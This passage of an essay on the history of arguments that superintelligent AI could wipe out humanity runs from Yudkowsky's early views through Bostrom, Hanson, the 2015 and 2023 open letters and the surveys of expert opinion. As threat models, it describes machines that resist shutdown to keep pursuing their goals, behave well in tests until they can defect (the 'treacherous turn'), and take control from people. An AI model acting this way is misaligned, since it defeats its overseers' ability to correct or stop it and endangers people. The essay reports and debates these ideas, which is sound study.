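A science-fiction story he was trying to write changed that. As he told it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a device that produced a chosen outcome through a physical effect, without any thought. He already had two other examples of things that produce unlikely results, evolution and human intelligence. With a third, he could see that all of them were what he called optimisation processes, which steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process need not be kind or understand what it is for. Looking back at his 1997 design with this in mind, he decided that it would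 have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In late 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped planning to write the code for an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained that he had always known he could die but had never quite believed that humanity's future could be destroyed. He had weighed risks against benefits and compared his project with rival projects, as if being the best of them would be enough. Now he thought that nature was "allowed to kill" even people who had done everything right, and he resolved not to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. He wrote that he lost status as a result, because other researchers respected people who had code, or at least claimed to be ready to write some.

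Yudkowsky wrote these accounts himself, about six years later. He admitted that he couldn't stand to read his old writing and wasn't sure of the order of events. An index of the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final step in 2003. The messages he posted from 1996 to 2000 confirm how enthusiastic he had been. It is harder to check whether the story about the plot device describes what convinced him or just when he noticed.

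After the change, he still expected superintelligence, thought it would decide everything, and meant his own group to build it. As late as October 2013, he said in a conversation that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, so the Institute's mission was to "just go do it". Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making group that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the conversation.

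### The argument for catastrophe

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the fullest early statement of his new view for a book on global catastrophic risks, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed other parts of the argument. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very clever machine could have almost any goal.
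2. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. A machine that can improve itself might become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. If its goals are even slightly wrong, people will then be unable to correct them, and the error may be fatal.

Bostrom's best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. To make as many as possible, it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that a machine with a sensible-sounding one could do the same.

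The first step, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, is the least disputed of the four. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, however. A pile of bricks could fall into almost any shape, but builders still make houses out of it. The thesis therefore doesn't show whether the methods engineers actually use tend to produce dangerous goals.

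The second step is that a machine that plans ahead would have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a machine expects to make a million paperclips a year for ten years, and its owner intends to switch it off after one. Obeying would mean making nine million fewer paperclips, so any plan that disables the switch and loses fewer than that scores higher. The same reasoning applies to a machine that cures diseases. It applies less well to a machine that doesn't plan ahead or whose goal is limited. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that people could build AI as a tool, like map software that works out a route but doesn't drive the car. His proposal had a commercial problem, because companies have good reason to build machines that act by themselves, which save their owners more work than machines that give advice. On limited goals, Bostrom argued that even a machine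 told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be quite certain of its count, and might take over more and more resources to check. That assumes the machine acts on tiny probabilities, which engineers might avoid.

For the third step, Yudkowsky took up I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer, but the reaction changed abruptly once each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself. At 0.9994, progress stops after about 1,700 improvements. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Slow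 progress before *k* passes 1 therefore doesn't guarantee slow progress afterwards. But nobody knew *k* for AI, and it might not stay the same, since designers may find the easy improvements first.

Yudkowsky illustrated the fourth step with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, then making human happiness the basic goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might seem to work perfectly while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful, it could cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of training machines by reward, with one rather simple kind of neural network.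 Yudkowsky explained in an email that he had singled out Hibbard only because others who made the same mistake had not published it.

Hibbard had a point about the example, since a machine clever enough to conquer the galaxy could surely tell a person from a picture. But Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on the machine being confused, because it might know what its makers meant and still pursue what they had rewarded. Researchers can learn only by experiment how far a small error in training leads to a large error in behaviour, and in 2008 they had no machines on which to run such experiments.

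Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with the Institute, raised another kind of objection in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). He complained that anyone who wanted a clear version of the argument had to assemble it from scattered writings. He did so and found that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. Small differences in confidence in them greatly change the estimated risk. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an 81% chance of catastrophe. At 80% each the result is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. These figures can understate the danger, because a catastrophe might happen without all four premises being true.

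Yudkowsky's chapter was milder than his later reputation suggests. He called it *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* because he thought AI might also be the best protection against other disasters. He made fun of people who reason that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them, without asking whether it would want to. He found the same fallacy in arguments that people shouldn't build AI because it could destroy humanity, or should build it because it could cure diseases. He declined to argue for restricting AI researchers' use of supercomputers, though he wrote that he wouldn't put much effort into fighting such a rule. By the time of his 2023 article in *Time*, he was calling for restrictions himself.

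### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff

The third step drew the most careful criticism. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated it with Yudkowsky for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog where they both wrote. Hanson also expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he doubted that one machine, or the small team that made it, would suddenly overtake everybody else.

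Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors it has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It wants money to work on them in secret, use each improvement to make the next, and then take over much of the world economy. Hanson expected investors to be sceptical, because tools have always helped to improve other tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually fade or spread to competitors. He counted only three in history that had permanently changed the pace of growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years after industry. A fourth change might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, but he expected a large part of the world to share in it, as had happened with industry.

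He also had a real example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California set out to build computer tools that would make its own staff better at building computer tools. The laboratory produced the mouse and early versions of much of what appears on a modern computer screen. Engelbart did not take over the world or the computer industry, and other firms developed most of his ideas.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved the most important part of the process, the brains of the people using them. An AI that rewrote its own program would be improving its own ability to make improvements, and he thought history contained no example to extrapolate from. The closest was the step from apes to humans. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains, yet people went to the Moon. Hanson thought the difference came more from language and culture,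 which let people accumulate what others had learned. If so, a new AI would also need a vast stock of knowledge, and trading for it would be easier than working everything out alone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about how AI would develop. Hanson expected useful systems to need enormous amounts of knowledge and money, and they did. He also expected many competitors, and no single team has left all the others behind. But he had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. General learning methods of the kind Yudkowsky thought more powerful have since done far better. These results don't settle what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

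In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute easier to resolve. He suggested that each side write down how much extra intelligence it expected from a given investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could prove one of them wrong.

### Kurzweil and the scientists in the middle

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had alarmed Bill Joy in a hotel bar, agreed with the pessimists about how powerful AI would become. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He based these forecasts on the steady fall in computer prices. The book has a long chapter on the dangers, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so in his view there would be no separate machine whose goals people needed to worry about. Yudkowsky replied, in effect,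 that nobody could predict an AI's goals from a graph of computing power.

Outsiders often failed to distinguish Yudkowsky's position from Kurzweil's. The journalist John Horgan later admitted in *Scientific American* that when he met Yudkowsky in 2008, he took him for a disciple of Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute made this mistake easy. Kurzweil sat on its board for a time, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, cited him for the use of "the Singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. At the end of 2012 the Institute sold its name to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote that the word "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told his readers to forget it.

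Most AI researchers accepted neither story. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists its 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who both later led AI work at Google. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. They named Kurzweil as the voice of utopia but mentioned only popular novels and films for the opposite extreme. Some members wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

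Horvitz and Selman didn't explain why the panel thought an intelligence explosion improbable, beyond remarking that AI had progressed gracefully and, in the view of its own scientists, rather disappointingly. They also reported that some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", which the panel should have done before judging one improbable. The panel did well on nearer problems, foreseeing malicious software that learns, disputes over who pays when an autonomous system does harm, and programs that express feelings they don't have.

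Several years later Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed since 2009. He recalled that the warnings then had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". Many of his colleagues had since changed their minds, mainly because computers were finally learning to see and hear, but there was still no consensus about what to do. His co-chair, Horvitz, started a century-long programme of studies on AI's effects. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the programme's origins to the panel.

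### Shared money and a shared forum

The pessimists shared friends and investors with some of the people who later built advanced AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. From 2006 the Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference where Kurzweil, sceptics and company founders spoke. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays on reasoning from Overcoming Bias to a new site, LessWrong, which became the pessimists' main meeting place. A quarter of the users surveyed in 2013 had found the site through a long Harry Potter story he began in 2010, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic.

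Shane Legg, a mathematician and computer scientist from New Zealand, was already part of this circle. In 2008 he commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete design to study. Other commenters replied that there was no point in winning a race to disaster. Two years later Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

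Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit and met Thiel at a party at his house, and he became a backer of their company, DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind while donating to the Institute. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of human extinction soon after the arrival of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million, and the founders got Google to promise an ethics board.

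Because of these connections, some people have accused the pessimists of starting the race they feared. Sam Altman made the same claim as a compliment in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and "helped deepmind get funded". The claim has some merit, as few other investors at the time would listen to anyone who talked about human-level AI. But the technical breakthrough of those years, a 2012 neural network that recognised photographs far better than its rivals, came from a university group in Toronto with no connection to LessWrong.

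The Singularity Institute still presented itself as hopeful. Its 2011 strategic plan said that machines with good goals "could bring unprecedented well-being". To show how influential such ideas were in Silicon Valley, the plan quoted an article by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had criticised the ideas there as a new religion.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom was an enthusiast too. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" shows how enthusiasm could turn into caution. Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies, and found that each second of delay wastes an immense number of possible lives. Losing that future altogether would still be far worse than reaching it late, because a settled universe would last for billions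 of years. By his figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This conclusion depends on expecting a wonderful future and counting people who may never exist.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in the summer of 2014. It opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One suggests learning to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. Bostrom then discusses how people might build a superintelligence, how fast it might gain power, and how they might control it. He warns in the preface that many of his points are "probably wrong".

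His most troubling addition to the argument was the "treacherous turn". A weak machine does best by behaving well, whatever its goals, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It might stop cooperating only when nobody could resist. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good goals. Critics find this suspiciously convenient, because it lets a pessimist discount every reassuring result. But other kinds of evidence could still count, such as inspecting the machine's inner workings or testing machines too simple to think of the strategy.

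The book sold far better than most dense works of philosophy and reached a *New York Times* bestseller list. *The Economist* considered much of it speculation built on plausible conjecture, but thought the subject deserved the effort. In a review called "I Still Don't Get Foom", Hanson accepted that machines would one day do nearly every mental task better than people, but complained that Bostrom, like Yudkowsky before him, had never shown why one project would get there so far ahead of the rest.

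The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea in *The New York Review of Books*, arguing that computers manipulate symbols and have no beliefs or desires, so they cannot have a motive to harm anyone. Arthur Samuel had made much the same argument to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Both arguments have the same weakness, since a chess program can beat people without having a desire to win in Searle's sense.

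## Famous names and the charge of alarmism, 2014 to 2022

Until 2014, few people outside a small circle of transhumanists, philosophers and AI researchers had come across the argument that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed some version of it, and newspapers around the world reported what they said. Many AI researchers and technology executives answered that the three men were alarmists or Luddites who didn't understand the technology.

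### Nine months of warnings

In May 2014 the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer, prompted four scientists to write about AI for the general public. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* names only Hawking in its headline, but he wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They called dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction "potentially our worst mistake in history". Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They listed the end of war, disease and poverty among the possible benefits and complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the dangers. They argued that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a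 few decades, people would surely do more than leave the lights on for them. The comparison assumes that highly intelligent machines will arrive, which many sceptics doubted.

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August. He added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark that Ladders, a careers site, later cited as an example of his "dystopian views". On 24 October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him about AI. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives his answer at length. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then said that "with artificial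 intelligence we're summoning the demon", like the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control it.

Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December 2014. The BBC had asked him about the new software that helped him speak, which used a simple form of AI to guess his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he called such primitive forms very useful, then said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By "full", a word the BBC left out of its headline, he meant AI that could match or surpass people. Like I. J. Good, he expected such AI to redesign itself faster and faster.

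Gates followed on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduces his answer: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted him with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not think AI presented any great risks. Yet Horvitz had just signed an open letter asking for more research on AI safety.

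None of these men gave a probability of disaster. Three of them were making impromptu remarks or answering a question, and their words reached the public as short quotations.

### The open letter of January 2015

The letter that Horvitz had signed came from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before. About 70 researchers had met in Puerto Rico at the start of January for three days of discussion, with no reporters present. On 11 January the institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories praised recent progress in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles. They called the potential benefits "huge" and thought it conceivable that AI would help eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our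 AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its most ominous phrase is "potential pitfalls".

The contents were mild enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign. Yudkowsky signed, as did his critics Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel. The other signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and would soon become one of the best-known critics of the warnings, also signed.

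Much of the press made the open letter sound more frightening than it was. Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article for the technology site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) carried a picture of the Terminator and described the signatories as promising that AI wouldn't end humanity. Other reporters were more accurate. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, described the letter as a call for attention to safety and ethics. Griffin's (2015) headline, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research*, was also fair, but his newspaper illustrated the article with out-of-control computers from the film *I, Robot*.

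Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying to their readers. Bart Selman, who had helped to write the Future of Life Institute's open letter, told the magazine that he and his colleagues wanted to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He called an AI takeover "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

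*Popular Science* went too far in the other direction, and added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. A research document attached to the letter included a section on the subject, and within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, explaining that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), had also helped to spread the coverage by linking to the CNET story as a sample. Reporters were right that some of the organisers feared catastrophe, but wrong to attribute that fear to thousands of signatories who had agreed only that AI should do what people want.

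### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-remembered reply to the warnings. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared trying to prevent evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He was mainly explaining his own choice of work, but a year later he used a shorter version of the comparison to dismiss the worry itself. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

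Ng's evidence came from machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He was partly right about the algorithms, since today's language models use a design that researchers introduced in 2017. But those models now translate well and do much else, so even "hundreds of years" looks far too long.

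Even if Ng had been right about the date, his conclusion wouldn't automatically follow. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), Russell argued that if people detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, they wouldn't wait until 2068 to act, because they couldn't know how long it would take to stop it. If a danger is 50 years away and the solution takes 40 years to develop, people have to start within ten years. Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, but companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He compared this to moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

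Ng's better point was that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. In 2008, Shane Legg had similarly questioned whether anyone could make an AI safe without a concrete design to study. Russell's asteroid comparison doesn't fully answer this objection, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit long before it arrives, while safety researchers in 2015 had to guess what a powerful AI would be like.

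Ng was more worried about jobs. He expected machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. By 2017 he thought hype about evil AI was helping to cover up this problem, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Critics focused on AI's present harms later made the same complaint about warnings of extinction.

Another common objection was that the people giving the warnings were outsiders. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2016 of an endless supply of stories about the opinions of eminent scientists and engineers who didn't work in AI. That described Hawking, Musk and Gates, but Russell and Legg did work in AI, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, listed other senior researchers who took the danger seriously. Still, Impett is right in *Prometheus Wired* that the movement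 did not begin with the worries of engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Its founders were mostly philosophers, physicists, wealthy donors and self-taught theorists, and AI researchers joined later.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In December 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote (ITIF, 2015). "Alarmists tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" was at the top of the list, and the press release named Musk and Hawking. On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote (ITIF, 2016).

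ITIF defined neo-Luddites as people who want to foil technological progress and seek a world largely free of risk and innovation. The winners did not fit this definition, as ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, more or less conceded. He said that Musk and Hawking were "of course not" Luddites personally and that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he argued that Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" had encouraged people who really were hostile to technology, and that frightened politicians and the public might cut support for research that would raise productivity and wages.

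This was a reasonable prediction, but Atkinson offered no evidence for it, and the most obvious example from that winter is evidence against it. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI, which they founded partly because they worried about who would control advanced AI, so Musk's fear led him to put more money into building it.

The list of nominees also shows how broadly ITIF used the word "Luddite". Nominees included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and Ohio, for banning red-light cameras, though people can oppose such cameras without fearing machines. Gizmodo found most of the nominations sensible but was troubled that people who worried about AI were called neo-Luddites. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* (2016) asked whether Isaac Asimov had been a Luddite too, since his fictional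 robots were forbidden to harm people. It predicted that if the award caught on, opponents would start giving technology enthusiasts "Frankenstein Awards".

### What Etzioni asked the experts

Etzioni also compared Musk and Hawking to the weavers who attacked mechanical looms. In March 2016 he tried to use data to settle what experts thought. On his behalf, the AAAI, the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

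| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September 2016 Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers did not see a threat.

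The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reasoning made him unworried. Bostrom himself thought that experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same numbers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

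Bostrom's own survey had asked about consequences. Dafoe and Russell reported that among the most-cited AI researchers who replied, more than half put at least a 15% chance on human-level AI turning out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This was better evidence than Etzioni's but still weak, because only 29 of the 100 researchers answered. Dafoe and Russell also combined the two bad outcomes, so a respondent who expected mass unemployment was counted along with one who expected extinction.

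A larger survey of AI researchers in 2016 quoted Russell's argument and asked separately whether it pointed to an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem at the time. Most respondents thought the problem was real, but 63% considered work on it less valuable than work on other problems in the field, according to Slate Star Codex. On the whole, respondents agreed with Russell that there was a danger and with Ng that it could wait.

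In his November response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a later article in which he listed signs that would show powerful AI was getting close, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that pass limited tests of language understanding. The list was more useful than the poll because readers could see what would change his mind. Language models have since passed the kind of test he had in mind, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities.

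Some researchers went further than Etzioni and doubted that superintelligence was possible. A September 2016 report from the century-long study that Horvitz had started said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument for this in the report and compared its authors to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He blamed "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against anything that looked like an attack. But he was guessing at his colleagues' motives, much like the people who made the charge of Luddism he objected to.

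### Zuckerberg against Musk

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". On 23 July a viewer of a live video asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's views. Zuckerberg said he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about his optimism again and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, noted that both men's businesses depended on AI.

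Zuckerberg said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Russell answered that this was like accusing nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He added that the accidents at Chernobyl and elsewhere had greatly slowed the nuclear industry's growth, so ignoring risks can also destroy benefits. This is a good answer to the claim that worried people oppose AI, but a weaker one to the claim that their warnings will delay it, because people can die as a result of a delay.

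Suppose self-driving cars would save a million lives a year, and safety measures would delay them by one year. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than one part in 7,500. Musk could easily believe that it would. Zuckerberg could answer that delaying self-driving cars does nothing to prevent extinction, so a million people would die for no benefit. Even people who agree about the value of safer cars can therefore disagree about the delay, and they learn little from accusing each other of irresponsibility or ignorance.

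### Tegmark redraws the camps

In *Life 3.0*, a popular book published in August 2017, Tegmark tried to replace these accusations with a classification of the people who discussed advanced AI. He divided them into three main groups. "Digital utopians" expected it this century and welcomed it. His main example was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who regarded digital life as a natural next step in evolution. "Techno-skeptics" such as Ng thought it was so far off, perhaps centuries, that there was no point in worrying. The "beneficial-AI movement", to which Tegmark belonged, thought it might well come this century and that a good outcome was possible but required work. He used the word "Luddites" only for a small group who were sure the outcome would be bad and opposed AI.

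This improved on a single scale from optimists to pessimists. It explains why Page and Ng could both be unworried while disagreeing about what machines would be able to do. It also separates concern from hostility to technology, which ITIF had conflated. Tegmark explained the concern by comparing humanity to ants in the way of a hydroelectric dam, whose engineers flood the anthill even though they don't hate ants.

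Tegmark's map favored his own group, however. Hardly anyone opposes beneficial AI, so the group's name makes disagreement with it sound perverse. The group was also very broad. Selman and Yudkowsky had both signed the 2015 letter, but Selman thought an AI takeover was a question for "a few people" to study, while Yudkowsky thought everything depended on it. The map also had no obvious place for people who doubted that superintelligence was coming but thought AI was already doing harm.

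### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had meanwhile become much gloomier. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, reported that a research effort begun in 2017 had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing a new strategy for MIRI, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and wasn't even going to try very hard. He argued that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with more dignity by at least improving its chances. Some readers hoped he was joking, because the post appeared on April Fools' Day and his final answer to an imaginary questioner played on the date. He and Soares later endorsed a colleague's explanation that only the title and that answer were jokes.

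Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. Log odds rank results in the same order as probability, but they make small gains look larger when the chance of survival is tiny, which gives people who think it is tiny a reason to keep going.

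Some readers found it had the opposite effect. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, called the framing "demotivating and depressing" and suggested one from card games instead. A losing player works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Yudkowsky had warned against relying on convenient assumptions, because people rarely stop at one. Someone who needs four independent lucky breaks, each with a 30% chance, has less than a 1% chance of getting them all. The two attitudes may still lead people to do much the same work.

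Other researchers disputed how likely catastrophe was. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student and later led alignment research at OpenAI, responded with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed. Christiano also thought there was a serious chance that AI would permanently take control from humanity, but he considered Yudkowsky far too confident and expected researchers to learn a good deal from experiments as AI advanced.

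MIRI did not give up, but *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the institute had become still more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority.

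## The pause letter of March 2023 and who signed it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was much more demanding than the institute's mild 2015 letter, which had attracted people who agreed on little else. Tens of thousands of people signed the new letter, but Yudkowsky, who expected AI to cause extinction, refused. When two students asked some of the early signatories why they had signed, few had extinction mainly in mind and hardly any expected a pause, although the public debate largely treated the signatories as believers in an AI apocalypse.

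### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to pause immediately. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. A system that met the rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing models, and nearly all other AI research could continue.

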